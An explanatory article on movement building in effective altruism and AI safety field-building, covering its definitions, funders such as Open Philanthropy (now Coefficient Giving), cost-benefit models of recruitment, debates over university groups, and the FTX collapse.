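# Movement building in effective altruism and AI safety

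## What movement building means, and who ranks and funds it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. Much of what they do is direct work, which means working on a problem itself, such as by testing a malaria vaccine or studying how an AI system might escape human control. Movement building means getting other people to work on such problems, through student groups, courses, conferences, career advice and grants. Its supporters argue that a good recruiter brings about more direct work than they could do alone.

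### The terms and where they blur

In the strict sense, movement building is work meant to increase the number, commitment or skill of people in EA. The reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes it as interventions aimed at "growing, shaping, or otherwise improving" EA. Shaping includes work that adds nobody to the movement, such as a workshop that makes existing members better at estimating probabilities.

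Community building refers to the same work, with an emphasis on looking after groups, events and relationships among people already interested in EA. Funders prefer the term "capacity building", meaning increasing the talent available for a set of problems, whether or not the recruits identify with EA. The problems are usually global catastrophic risks (GCR), which are risks of harm on a worldwide scale, such as engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI. AI safety field-building has the narrower aim of recruiting, training and connecting people to work on risks from AI, and doesn't require allegiance to EA. Used loosely, "movement building" covers all of these.

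An EA student group that holds a weekly discussion and takes a trip to a conference is both movement building and community building. It is also capacity building if its members go on to work on catastrophic risks, for example in pandemic preparedness. Members who become bankers and give a tenth of their salaries to malaria charities enlarge the movement without adding to the talent available for catastrophic risks.

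An AI safety course that never mentions EA is field-building and capacity building, but it doesn't produce effective altruists. The same money can pay for both this kind of project and EA movement building. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, draws mainly on Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In June 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2023), Open Philanthropy recommended $11 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA conferences, supports local groups and hosts the EA Forum. It later recommended about $25.6 million over three years for BlueDot Impact, which teaches online courses on AI safety. Good Ventures lists both grants under capacity building for catastrophic risks.

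Researchers who train students are harder to classify. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours treats research as direct work that can also build the field. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) notes that an academic may train dozens of students, but that one who cares little for mentoring will develop little talent. Claire Zabel, who then led Open Philanthropy's grants in this area, went further in a March 2022 update, writing that one conceptual insight can open up several narrower questions for newcomers to work on, and that a new organisation creates jobs for people who would never found one.

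If that is right, results alone cannot separate the two categories, because nearly all good research recruits somebody. Purpose is a better test. A supervisor who takes on students to finish a paper is doing direct work, while one who takes them on to add researchers to the field is building it, though both may do the same work each day. Some cases are still disputable. 80,000 Hours counts research management and grantmaking as field-building, along with *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop that could equally be called research.

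### How the names changed

The EA Forum's entry on movement building is now titled "Building effective altruism", though its web address still contains "movement-building". The Forum's revision history shows that the older phrase was removed in stages. The opening sentence already used the new wording when an editor, Amber Dawn, rewrote the entry in October 2023 and took "movement building" out of the sentence that gives examples. The earlier text had warned only that too much growth might make members less effective. She added that a bigger movement may find it harder to hold nuanced discussions, protect its priorities and coordinate.

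Open Philanthropy's team changed its name more thoroughly. In March 2022 Zabel called it the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team, and it also went by "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, above all by preventing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is a leading moral priority. By autumn 2023 Open Philanthropy was advertising jobs on a Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team, a name that mentions neither effective altruism nor longtermism.

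Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that the whole portfolio had dropped the word "longtermism" because the organisation did not regard AI and engineered pandemics as only long-term issues. Although Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of EA organisations, he also wanted "a little more independence" from the EA community and brand, which it did not control. He did not connect that wish with the team's new name. But a sister programme also dropped effective altruism from its title. *Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers Program* (Basnak and Snowden, 2025) gives its former name as Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing).

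The grants changed less abruptly than the labels. In 2023 the renamed team still listed CEA and 80,000 Hours among its larger grantees, and Coefficient Giving's page for a current fund, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, still offers support to projects that strengthen the EA movement. But the team's work has shifted towards AI. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026), who works on the team, writes that it aims to increase the talent working to prevent global catastrophes and now concentrates mostly on AI. Bergal also thinks that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, while newcomers now more often encounter AI safety first.

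The grantmaker itself changed its name from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, for other reasons. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same, although Open Philanthropy was advising a growing number of other donors, and that "open" referred partly to a degree of transparency it had since found hard to maintain.

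### How 80,000 Hours ranks it

80,000 Hours ranks both the world's problems and the careers that address them. In 2021 it rated building EA a "highest priority area", at the top of a list of global issues judged by their importance, tractability (how much difference extra effort makes) and neglectedness (how few others are working on them). In 2025 it shifted its own work towards AI. By April 2026 its site menu listed "Building the field of AI safety" among its AI-focused career paths and "Help build the effective altruism community" among "other top paths", alongside journalism and nuclear security. The menu did not include building EA in its seven core problems or its six emerging priorities. The EA Forum entry still quoted the 2021 rating in November 2026, when it was long out of date.

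This is a move down relative to AI, though it is hard to measure precisely because the 2021 list ranked problems and the 2026 menu sorts careers. 80,000 Hours still recommends the work. In its reviews of the two careers, it concludes that each may be the best way for someone well suited to it to have a social impact.

The two recommendations rest on different arguments. 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism fieldbuilding* argues from uncertainty about which problems are most urgent. The EA community could grow a great deal, and some of its members will change fields if a different problem turns out to be more urgent, so an investment in them keeps its value when opinions about priorities change. The case for AI safety field-building starts from a problem already chosen, and is based on the view that the field has too few skilled people and that too few of them are willing to recruit and train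 others. The more confident 80,000 Hours becomes that AI is the most important problem, the less it needs people who are ready to switch, so the drop in the ranking is roughly what one would expect.

To show that field-building works, 80,000 Hours cites growth from a few dozen people working full-time on AI risk in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. It credits some of the increase to public interest in large language models and gives no figure for the rest. Its evidence that field-building is neglected is mixed. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in AI safety in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of other kinds. The ratio is weak evidence by itself, because a field should have more researchers than organisers. Stronger evidence comes from the think tank IAPS, which drew thousands of applications for one round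 of its policy fellowship but, at the same time, heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run it.

The same review lists the drawbacks for the person who takes such a job: weaker credentials outside AI safety, no obvious way in, and lower median pay than technical work. It also acknowledges that a recruiter can lead people into worse work than they would have found on their own, or put off the most capable people. 80,000 Hours believes these harms are much rarer than the benefits, though it admits that people who never join are hard to survey.

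80,000 Hours acknowledges in its review of EA fieldbuilding that recommending jobs at EA organisations may look self-promotional, since it is one. It answers that failing to recommend what it does itself would be a contradiction, and that it would not want everyone on this path, "since then we'd only build a community and never do anything". That is a fair defence of its sincerity, but it gives an outsider no further reason to believe the ranking.

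The same page also discloses a grant from Coefficient Giving, and Bergal says 80,000 Hours is one of her team's biggest grantees. She also commented on drafts of the 2026 review of AI safety field-building, which cites the grantmaker's own survey of careers as evidence. These ties don't make the rankings wrong, but they do make agreement between the funder and the ranker closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

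### What the funder wanted, and what it spent

Zabel took over the movement-building grants in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had handled them part-time, and by March 2022 she led a team of four. The team aimed to increase and support the pool of people able to work on longtermist projects, leaving the projects themselves to others. She thought this was a good use of money because most of those projects were short of suitable people.

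Zabel's main news was that the team had changed its method. It had once spent its time deciding whether each proposal was good enough to fund, but by 2022 she had concluded that most were. The funds available for longtermist work had risen, and the careers survey suggested that earlier grants had brought in promising people at a reasonable rate. So the staff turned to creating programmes to which people could apply, such as scholarships and grants for designing courses. They also began to ask how much good work a grant would produce per hour of committed people's time, rather than per dollar. Zabel illustrated the difference by comparing career advice with scholarships. When 80,000 Hours advises someone into a new career, the change takes a moderate amount of money and a lot of an adviser's time. A scholarship may bring about the same change with far more money and no adviser, so it can produce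 more per hour even though advice produces more per dollar.

That reasoning depends on money being plentiful. Eight months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending a major source of funding for the same causes, and Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants on catastrophic risks.

Zabel admitted that she had hired too slowly, spread the team over too many projects, and kept asking grantees for too much information. Berger later said that hiring had been too slow across the whole catastrophic-risk portfolio, where grantmaking grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the programme staff only doubled. Zabel also worried that the team would favour projects with impressive numbers or famous names over slower work with exceptional individuals, and that she herself might be avoiding the more pessimistic accounts of AI risk. That last worry is in some tension with asking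 grantees for less information, because a funder with less evidence is less able to catch its own wishful thinking. She did name a test, saying that she would become much more pessimistic about the team's work if the community's growth did not pick up within a year or two.

She stepped down in early 2024, and Berger, in *Introducing Open Philanthropy’s New Leadership Team*, named Eli Rose as interim lead. Over the whole period the team's giving rose roughly ninefold:

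| Year | Team's grants | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $17 million | Zabel |
| 2020 | about $26 million | Zabel |
| 2021 | about $60 million | Zabel |
| 2022 | over $100 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | over $150 million | Bergal |

The job advertisement that gave the 2022 figure describes it as more than double the previous year's. If Zabel counted 2021 in the same way, the 2022 figure would be nearer $120 million. The available figures give only a rough bound for the two missing years. In May 2025 the team's page at Open Philanthropy gave a running total of more than 1,270 grants and $440 million. Subtracting 2019 to 2022 leaves over $200 million for the years before 2019 and after 2022 combined. If the page was up to date, the team is unlikely to have averaged much more than $100 million a year after 2022, so the rapid growth had stopped for a while.

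Zabel cautioned against reading too much into such sums, since she believed that the best tenth of her team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. The sums do show how much priority the funder gives the work. Bergal reports that the team had 11 staff in March 2026, a third of Coefficient Giving's capacity for making AI grants. Its largest grantees included CEA and BlueDot, as well as MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, and Constellation, which runs a research centre in Berkeley. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The funder so now spends about as much on finding and training people as on technical research.

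The shortage that Zabel described in 2022 has since returned on a larger scale. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), a hiring post by Coefficient Giving staff, expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year and said that money would go unspent because there were too few people to investigate proposals. One commenter doubted this and named five organisations, including MATS, that could each use another $10 million well. The reply was that some groups were trying to find other donors, some could spend more but not well enough to meet the funding bar, and some were waiting in the queue.

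## Why recruiting others might do more good than direct work

Coefficient Giving's near-even split of money between recruitment and technical AI safety research makes sense only if recruiters do roughly as much good as researchers. The usual argument for this is the multiplier argument, which Bergal sets out in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Someone with a little spare time can spend it on direct work or on persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. Persuading the friend adds a whole career of direct work, which nearly doubles the recruiter's own lifetime impact.

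### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the friend is about as able as the recruiter, can be persuaded with little effort, and would not have joined anyway. The friend's career must also be more valuable than the recruiter's own work, since recruiting takes time away from that work.

These conditions rarely hold in full, and the shortfalls multiply. Suppose the friend has forty working years ahead but would do half as much good per year as the recruiter, has a one in five chance of being persuadable, and, if persuadable, has an even chance of joining anyway. The expected gain is 40 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or two years of the recruiter's own work. That would easily justify a weekend of conversation, but not three years of full-time organising. So almost everyone in a field has a reason to do some recruiting, but the reason to recruit for a living is weaker, because a full-time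 recruiter has to keep finding people who are able, willing and not already going to join.

The same reasoning applies to money. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a share of their income. *Building an effective altruism community*, an introduction to the cause, cites the organisation's estimate that its members had already given $6 to effective charities for every dollar it had spent on its community. But that is an average, and a donor needs to know how much the next dollar will raise, which will be less than $6 if the organisation pays for its best activities first.

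Bergal thinks many people who would only just get hired at METR, RAND, Anthropic's safety teams and similar employers could found or help start a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good there. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Her surveys, in which people credit programmes with shaping their careers, offer evidence on whether recruits can be persuaded, but little on the value of the research that would be displaced. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, told her he didn't know how many of those hires could found or help start such an organisation, but he thought the mentoring programme MATS had been at least competitive with Redwood as a way of getting safety research done.

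The case for recruiting also depends on the recruits doing good. Some people who join through AI safety will end up making AI more powerful. One commenter on Bergal's essay argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to recruit people worried about AI, and that if those companies count as results of recruiting, its record is probably strongly negative. Bergal replied that anyone who blames recruiters for the labs should also credit them with the movement that prepares for catastrophic risks, without which the world would face those risks more blindly. She added that so much money and talent now flows into AI for other reasons that new recruits can hardly speed it up. This second point matters more to anyone deciding what to do now, because it holds even if the early recruiters did more harm than good.

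### What one more recruit is worth

In Bergal's example, the friend either joins or never does. But a growing movement would have reached many of its recruits eventually, so recruiting them now may only make them join sooner. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) worked out the value of earlier joining in *How valuable is movement growth?* His model places each person on two scales: awareness, meaning how much they know about the movement, and inclination, meaning how favourably they see it or would see it if they knew more. Members are high on both. As awareness spreads, some people join and others become opponents.

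Suppose that the movement has a natural final size, either because the useful work will run out or because nearly everyone will come to agree with it. Recruiting then changes only how soon the movement gets there, and Cotton-Barratt values it as follows:

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

In his example, a movement of 10,000 people gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it one day ahead of schedule, so each of the 90,000 people still to come joins a day earlier. That adds about 250 years of one person's work, or about 25 years per extra recruit. This is the whole gain, including the recruit's own work, because the movement ends up with 100,000 members either way. A recruit is therefore worth as many years of work as the movement would take to reach its final size at its present pace.

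The answer depends on that final size. A recruit is worth about 2.5 years if the movement stops growing at 20,000 members, and about 2,500 years if it reaches 10 million. The formula assumes that an intervention advances the whole process of growth. Getting ten people who are almost members to fill in the form doesn't do that, and Cotton-Barratt would discount such recruits by up to a factor of ten. The formula also works poorly where outside events drive growth, because an extra member today then does little to bring in later ones. This is a problem for applying it to AI safety, where public interest in large language models drove some of the growth.

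The calculation changes again if recruiting can alter the movement's final size. Suppose the same 10,000 people are now on course to become a million, and a stunt brings in 300 recruits but permanently puts off 1% of potential supporters. The stunt lowers the final size by 10,000, even though 1% of the current size is only 100 people, fewer than the stunt recruits. Having 990,000 people join a month earlier adds about 82,500 years of work, but having 10,000 fewer people for the twenty years after growth stops loses 200,000. On these figures, the stunt is worthwhile only if the movement lasts less than about eight years at full size.

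A small improvement in reputation can have a similarly large effect in the other direction. If attitudes among a billion people follow a bell curve and only those at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average join, the movement will have about 72,000 members. If a better reputation lowers the threshold to 3.7, another 35,000 will join. Cotton-Barratt concluded that EA should usually prioritize being liked over being known, and should avoid needless controversy.

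He also applied the formula to EA in 2015, guessing that it had 3,000 members, gained 10 a day and would most likely end up with between 50,000 and 50 million. After several discounts, he valued a new member at about $300,000 of direct work, or sixty years of what he assumed an average member contributed. He called the inputs "basically pulled out of my head", and the growth rate was probably too high. At 10 a day, EA would have passed 10,000 members within two years, but *Making Effective Altruism Enormous*, written several years later, estimated that at most 10,000 people strongly embraced it. In the formula, slower growth towards the same final size makes each recruit worth more, but in practice slow growth also suggests a smaller final size, which reduces a recruit's value.

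Nuño Sempere and Philip Trammell modelled how a movement should divide its people and money between recruitment, direct work and earning more money over the very long run. In their model, a fixed share of members leaves each year, and the returns to recruitment diminish so steeply that even unlimited money cannot keep membership growing. Membership therefore levels off once new recruits only replace the members who leave. They derive this for a "patient" movement, roughly one that values the future enough to let its investments grow. Its spending on both recruitment and direct work keeps rising exponentially, but almost always at different rates, so one of them eventually takes nearly all the money. Members' time settles into a constant split between the two. Sempere and Trammell acknowledge that a rich movement can grow forever if returns diminish more gently. The model also treats members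 as identical and ignores the recruits whom good direct work attracts. Because it describes a movement's eventual state, it is of little use to one that is a decade or two old.

### The meta trap

Sempere and Trammell call the case in which recruitment takes nearly all the money "Ponzi-esque". The label is a little unfair, since some members still do direct work. But a real movement could neglect direct work altogether. Peter Hurford, who donated to EA recruitment projects himself, had earlier warned of this, calling it the "meta trap". He took the worry from the journalist Dylan Matthews, who feared a movement "really good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at actually helping people".

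Hurford's example was a donation that pays someone to find mentors for student groups, whose members will later give to charity. If such a plan has five steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only about 33%. That overstates the risk for a project that supports many groups, because it can still succeed if some of them collapse. Hurford also worried that students would learn that recruiting is the best thing to do and go on to recruit more recruiters, like the imaginary "Club Club" he used to joke about, whose only activity was finding new members. He gave half his donations to recruitment and similar projects and half to charities that help people directly.

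Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that everyone already agreed recruitment could go too far, and that the useful question was how much of it EA was doing. He estimated that less than 5% of the movement's resources went to "meta" work, which for him included research on which charities to support, and he thought the right share was 10–20%. Taken literally, Hurford's warning supported doing more meta work, since his even split would have expanded it tenfold.

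This reply was good at the time, but it is weaker now that Coefficient Giving spends about as much on capacity-building as on technical research. That comparison overstates recruitment's share of all spending on AI risk, because it leaves out policy grants and the AI companies' own safety teams. Still, people can no longer defend a larger budget for AI safety recruitment just by pointing out how small the current one is.

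A follow-up to Hurford's essay described how recruiters can collectively overestimate their results even when each one's estimate is correct. Suppose that five organisations each spend $1,000 on the same person, who then does $2,000 worth of good but would have dropped out if any one of them had been missing. Each can correctly report that its $1,000 led to $2,000 worth of good, although together they spent $5,000.

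Direct work can also recruit people. Hurford pointed out that the charity evaluator GiveWell had attracted donors mainly through the quality of its research. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought that a shortage of credible direct work was limiting interest in existential risks, such as human extinction, so doing such work visibly was one of the best ways to grow the field. Where that is true, moving researchers into recruitment can slow recruitment.

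### If there is little time left

The multiplier argument counts a friend's whole career, which may be too generous if AI will soon transform the world. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It rates outreach to high-school and college students as much less valuable in the 2027 case. With longer timelines, recruits have time to train others. Forethought estimates that EA has grown by 10–25% a year, and at those rates a community would reach 1.2–1.6 times its original size in two years and 2.6–9.3 times in ten.

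Bergal accepts the objection for high-school students. For others, she replies that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, so most capacity-building still looks very good even if there is very little time. She relies on cases she has seen, which probably include more successes than failures, but her reply does save the basic argument. If only the next two years matter and a recruit needs one of them to learn, the recruit still contributes a year of work, far more time than the few conversations it took to recruit them. There is no longer time, however, for recruits to go on to recruit others. As of December 2026, even a first recruit would have little time to contribute, since someone who starts now and needs a full year to learn will be ready only just before the 2027 deadline.

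A commenter on Bergal's essay raised a different problem, guessing that perhaps half of the people who begin AI safety work in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' own research ability. Another replied that people in the field do most of their good by helping others understand the situation and respond to it, and the first agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. If so, short timelines are more a reason to recruit different people, especially those with relevant experience, than a reason to stop recruiting. They also favour direct work for anyone already able to do it. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well should concentrate on scenarios with shorter timelines, while funders can probably do more in those with medium timelines.

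### A small movement or a large one

Cotton-Barratt's formula treats every member as equally useful. In a foreword added in 2017, he said that he had left out the effort of communication and coordination, which rises as a movement grows, so doubling its size might add much less than double the value. People also differ in how much they can contribute. Ideally, a movement might include as many people as possible who are very well placed to help, without so many others that they get in the way. For some problems, that would mean quite a small community. He had missed this when thinking about global poverty, which benefits from more supporters even when it already has many.

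The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* presents a three-factor model in which a person's impact is the product of their resources, their dedication and their "realization", which is roughly how well they use what they devote to helping others. Because the factors multiply, someone with ten times the usual amount of each has a thousand times the usual impact. CEA infers that some people may have many orders of magnitude more impact than others. That favours selective recruitment if recruiters can recognise such people early, but the model doesn't help them do so.

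CEA's fidelity model gives another reason for caution. A way of spreading ideas has high fidelity if it can convey many ideas with their qualifications and allows feedback. Long conversations have high fidelity, and arguments on Twitter have low fidelity. Philosophers added many qualifications when they argued for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, but newspapers turned the idea into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." CEA therefore preferred conferences, local groups and detailed articles to the mass media.

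A campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists in using social media accepted the model but disputed this use of it. The campaigner argued that people will discuss EA on social media whether or not its organisations take part, and if they stay away, newcomers will see only other people's versions of it. The fair comparison is therefore between a simplified account from EA organisations and one from someone else. This is a good objection to staying silent, though it rests on experience in politics rather than a test with EA's own audience.

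For choosing between projects, CEA uses a funnel. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *The funnel model* borrows the idea from sales, where many people hear of a product, fewer read about it and fewer still buy it. CEA at first concentrated on the bottom, helping people who already contributed to move into full-time work. It now tries to grow every level, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* reports gains of 20–25% at each of them in 2025:

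| What people had done | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Explored EA, for example by reading several pages of its website | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Engaged repeatedly, for example by finishing an online course | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Started to act on EA principles, judged mainly by attendance at EA Global conferences | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Made a significant contribution, judged mainly by their jobs | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

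A funnel measures how close people are to the movement, not how much good they do. CEA concedes in *The Concentric Circles model* that Bill Gates has probably had more impact than nearly everyone in EA without being highly engaged in it. In *The funnel or the individual*, Agarwalla and Khandelwal (2021) object that the model defines engagement largely by what people contribute to the movement and assumes they progress in a straight line.

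*My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026), by a former manager of CEA's grants to local groups, says that CEA judged a group mainly by whether its members had gone on to promising jobs. Organisers who gave career advice therefore had a reason to steer people towards jobs that CEA would recognise, whether or not those jobs suited them. In hbesceli's view, a movement that claims to ask openly how to do the most good had in practice already chosen the answers. Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, replied that asking the question helps nobody until people act on it, and that CEA needs some way to check whether they do. Both points are reasonable, but the incentive comes from tying a group's funding to its members' jobs, and CEA could track those jobs without basing funding on them.

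Those who want a much larger movement doubt that a select group can achieve enough. In *An argument for broad and inclusive "mindset-focused EA"*, Kaj Sotala (2017) imagines a society with no interest in science, where a thinker can either found a small academy of brilliant researchers or make the whole society friendly to science a century early. The second option would produce many academies. Sotala likewise wants EA to help people be more effective within causes they have already chosen, even if the cause is training guide dogs. One commenter answered that Britain's scientific culture owed a lot to the Royal Society, an elite group that concentrated on doing science. Another, Carl Shulman, warned that optimising for one narrow goal can lead people to recommend things that are bad overall. For example, a charity that counts only carbon emissions could conclude that the world would be better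 off without any given resident of a rich country.

*Making Effective Altruism Enormous* argues that the movement should be at least a thousand times larger, with most members keeping ordinary jobs and giving perhaps a tenth of their income. Americans already give about half a trillion dollars a year to charity, so even slightly better choices of charity would redirect a lot of money. A commenter objected that people who care most about the long-term future need a few recruits with particular skills, and that even donations come disproportionately from a few large donors. The author expected a more welcoming movement to find skilled recruits more easily, but neither of them had data.

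The two sides are partly talking about different shortages. A malaria charity can use money from a million strangers, so mass outreach suits it well. Some AI safety funders say they cannot find enough people to investigate proposals, and a million new supporters would help only if some of them could do that work.

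## University groups, the FTX collapse and what changed afterwards

EA has done much of its recruiting at universities. Most students have not settled on a career, so a conversation can redirect decades of their work, which is much less likely with an established professional. *Building a campus EA group in no time*, a guide by a graduate student who helped revive Princeton's EA group, adds that nobody can predict who will do important work, and that people already in important jobs underrate beginners. The author, who also works part-time at Coefficient Giving, judged an hour of organising about as valuable as an hour of grantmaking.

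### How a group works

University groups usually start the academic year with a stall at the student activities fair, free books and an introductory talk. Interested students then apply for a "fellowship", a weekly reading group led by another student. Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia's group, described the fellowship's eight sessions in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), and admitted exaggerating a little. The first three sessions covered the chance to do good, the differences between charities, and animals. The next three covered existential risk, longtermism and AI. The seventh was for participants' own views, and in the last they were urged to attend conferences and retreats.

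Organisers also invite members to talk one-to-one about EA and their careers, and some record these conversations in the kind of database that sales teams use. Keen members go on retreats, often with students from other universities, and apply to EA Global, the main conference of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The conference accepted about three-quarters of undergraduate applicants in 2024, according to the *CEA Groups Team* page. Students then apply for internships, research programmes or grants, or take over the group themselves.

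All this can happen quickly. Three months after getting involved, Banerjee flew to San Francisco, had about thirty one-to-one meetings at EA Global and then attended a retreat for longtermist organisers. He became president soon after he came home. Most students stop much earlier. Across the groups it supported in 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism counted about 2,100 people at introductory events, 935 who finished a fellowship and 360 who were highly engaged, though some of the 360 had probably joined in earlier years.

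Most student clubs run on volunteers, but many EA organisers were paid, mainly through Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship. Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous", without giving the amount. He thought being paid had not made him take the job more seriously, and that most organisers came from wealthy families and did not need the money. He suggested paying according to need, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour. A CEA staff member replied that she had worked several part-time jobs as a student, and that being paid to organise had let her spend the time on her group. Her case supports paying those who need it, but CEA found need hard to check. Instead, CEA made its own stipends opt-in and considered ending them.

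### Converts or open inquiry

In May 2022 Theo Hawking argued in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* that groups were driving away the people EA most needed. Organisers judged themselves by how many "highly engaged EAs" they produced. Some read from persuasive scripts or kept notes on students without asking them. One told Hawking that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, he would "kind of want to" play them.

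Hawking illustrated the danger with two imaginary students. Alice has met many people with strange and persuasive ideas, so she disputes the assumptions in the first session. The organisers thank her and carry on as before. Bob doesn't know what to do with his life and is very glad to get an answer. An organiser with a target to meet will spend time on Bob, and if enough groups do the same, the movement gradually loses its critics. The organisers may never notice, because people who walk out of an introductory talk rarely explain why.

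James, from the Global Challenges Project, which ran student workshops, agreed with most of Hawking's advice but doubted the diagnosis. In his experience, groups were small, chaotic and "not very good at optimising for anything in particular". Organisers had a few hours a week and talked to people who already agreed, because that was easier. If he is right, groups need more time and staff, and changing the target would do little to help Alice.

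Other commenters disagreed about the evidence. A Cambridge organiser reported overhearing about ten groups of three call EA a cult after passing its stall, at a fair attended by 2,000–3,000 people. A sceptic replied that these were snap judgements by teenagers, and that it was just as easy to imagine a doubter joining and a believer staying away. The organiser's account shows that EA had a reputation problem on at least one campus before FTX collapsed, but not that groups were losing better people than they gained. Hawking suggested offering pizza to people who had dropped out in return for their honest opinions, which would be a cheap way to find out.

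### Deference on AI safety

Banerjee's main complaint was that students adopted the group's conclusions without working through the reasoning themselves. Every highly engaged member he knew had settled on AI safety, except those who already cared about animals or had a background in biology. In the last week of a fellowship he led, two of the five participants named AI safety the most pressing problem, though neither had studied AI. He steered those two towards conferences and workshops and did not follow up with the other three.

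He thought retreats made this worse. At his own, nearly everyone told him that AI safety mattered most, and he had no time to look up the counterarguments. He went home convinced, and for months other members rewarded him socially for saying so. But he suspected that he was overstating the influence of organisers, since the people who stayed may have thought this way already. Slower retreats would help if groups are persuading people too fast, but if students who disagree are leaving, groups need to offer more to those who care about global health or animals.

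*Doing EA Better*, a long critique by an anonymous group of EAs, made a similar charge against the whole movement, calling it too homogeneous, hierarchical and insular. The group believed that many people in the movement agreed but kept quiet for fear of losing jobs or funding. Such fear would explain the group's anonymity, but it also makes the claim hard to check.

Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, replied to Banerjee that he had felt such pressure himself. He pointed out that a local group can easily count new AI safety researchers, but not people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He mainly proposed giving AI safety its own movement, so that EA could remain an open question with several possible answers. Another commenter, who had come to AI safety through EA's principles, objected that this would push people like them out of EA for applying those principles.

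CEA replied that it already screened organisers by raising counterarguments in interviews. It most often turned groups down because their organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the arguments. It defended retreats as a rare chance for students to think about changing their plans, but urged students to keep friends outside EA who would argue with them. This screening should produce better-informed organisers, but it doesn't test whether first-year students feel free to disagree with them.

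### Free flights and restaurant dinners

EA groups had once bonded over their discomfort at eating in expensive restaurants. *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022) reports that by April 2022 some were paying for weekly restaurant dinners, and students could fly across the Atlantic to conferences for free. Moskovitz, Tuna and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had each pledged billions of dollars. Rosenfeld thought most of the spending was justified, even though about $5,000 given to a good charity could save a life. But he was now hearing more objections to the spending than to EA's ideas, including from committed members.

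He also worried that money would distort people's judgement, since a student who gets paid trips for running a longtermist group has little reason to look for flaws in longtermism. Several organisers had told him they were not convinced by longtermism but went along with it because of the funding, and he had heard people discuss, perhaps jokingly, whether to pretend to be EAs for a free trip. Others feared grift by people who had never shared EA's values.

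Some commenters had the opposite reaction to the spending. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger said that EA's early reluctance to spend money, even where the benefits clearly exceeded the costs, had made him doubt that members took their ideals seriously. Ben West found that job candidates asked why salaries were not higher more often than they asked why salaries were so high. Todd, of 80,000 Hours, agreed that frugality had been a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, but said it had also put off people with families or little money. He suggested that members show they were serious by giving away 10% of their income. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill called for "judicious ambition" and warned that EA could also fail by not using the money it had.

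These are good answers to the complaint that the spending looked bad, since frugality can put people off too. They do less to address Rosenfeld's worry about judgement. Giving away 10% is some evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still be reluctant to question their views when holding those views gets their travel paid for.

### Beginners as advisers

Hawking was also troubled that some people running groups had known about EA for less than a year. This is hard to avoid in a fast-growing movement. If membership doubles every year, half the members joined within the past year. But these organisers were advising other students on their careers, often with little work experience themselves and, under the CEA grants that hbesceli criticised, with their own funding at stake.

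James admitted that he had probably done outreach badly when he was new, arguing with people because the conclusions seemed obvious to him. He advised organisers to be patient and to remember that it was not their job to make anyone an EA. CEA turned to training, and in December 2024 its Uni Groups Team (2024) announced in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes* that it would not run its winter retreat for organisers or its summer internship, so that it could concentrate on a mentoring programme lasting from three weeks to a semester. Mentoring can teach an organiser to listen, but it cannot teach them what working in a government ministry is like. A student who wants to know that is better off talking to someone who has done it, and a good organiser can introduce them.

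### Bankman-Fried as recruit and funder

Until November 2022, Bankman-Fried looked like one of the greatest successes of movement building. As a student at MIT, he had considered working for animal welfare groups until MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by earning to give. He went into finance and later founded FTX. Its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had committed about $160 million by September 2022. Two months later, FTX failed because it could not return deposits it had passed to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. In 2023, a jury convicted him of fraud.

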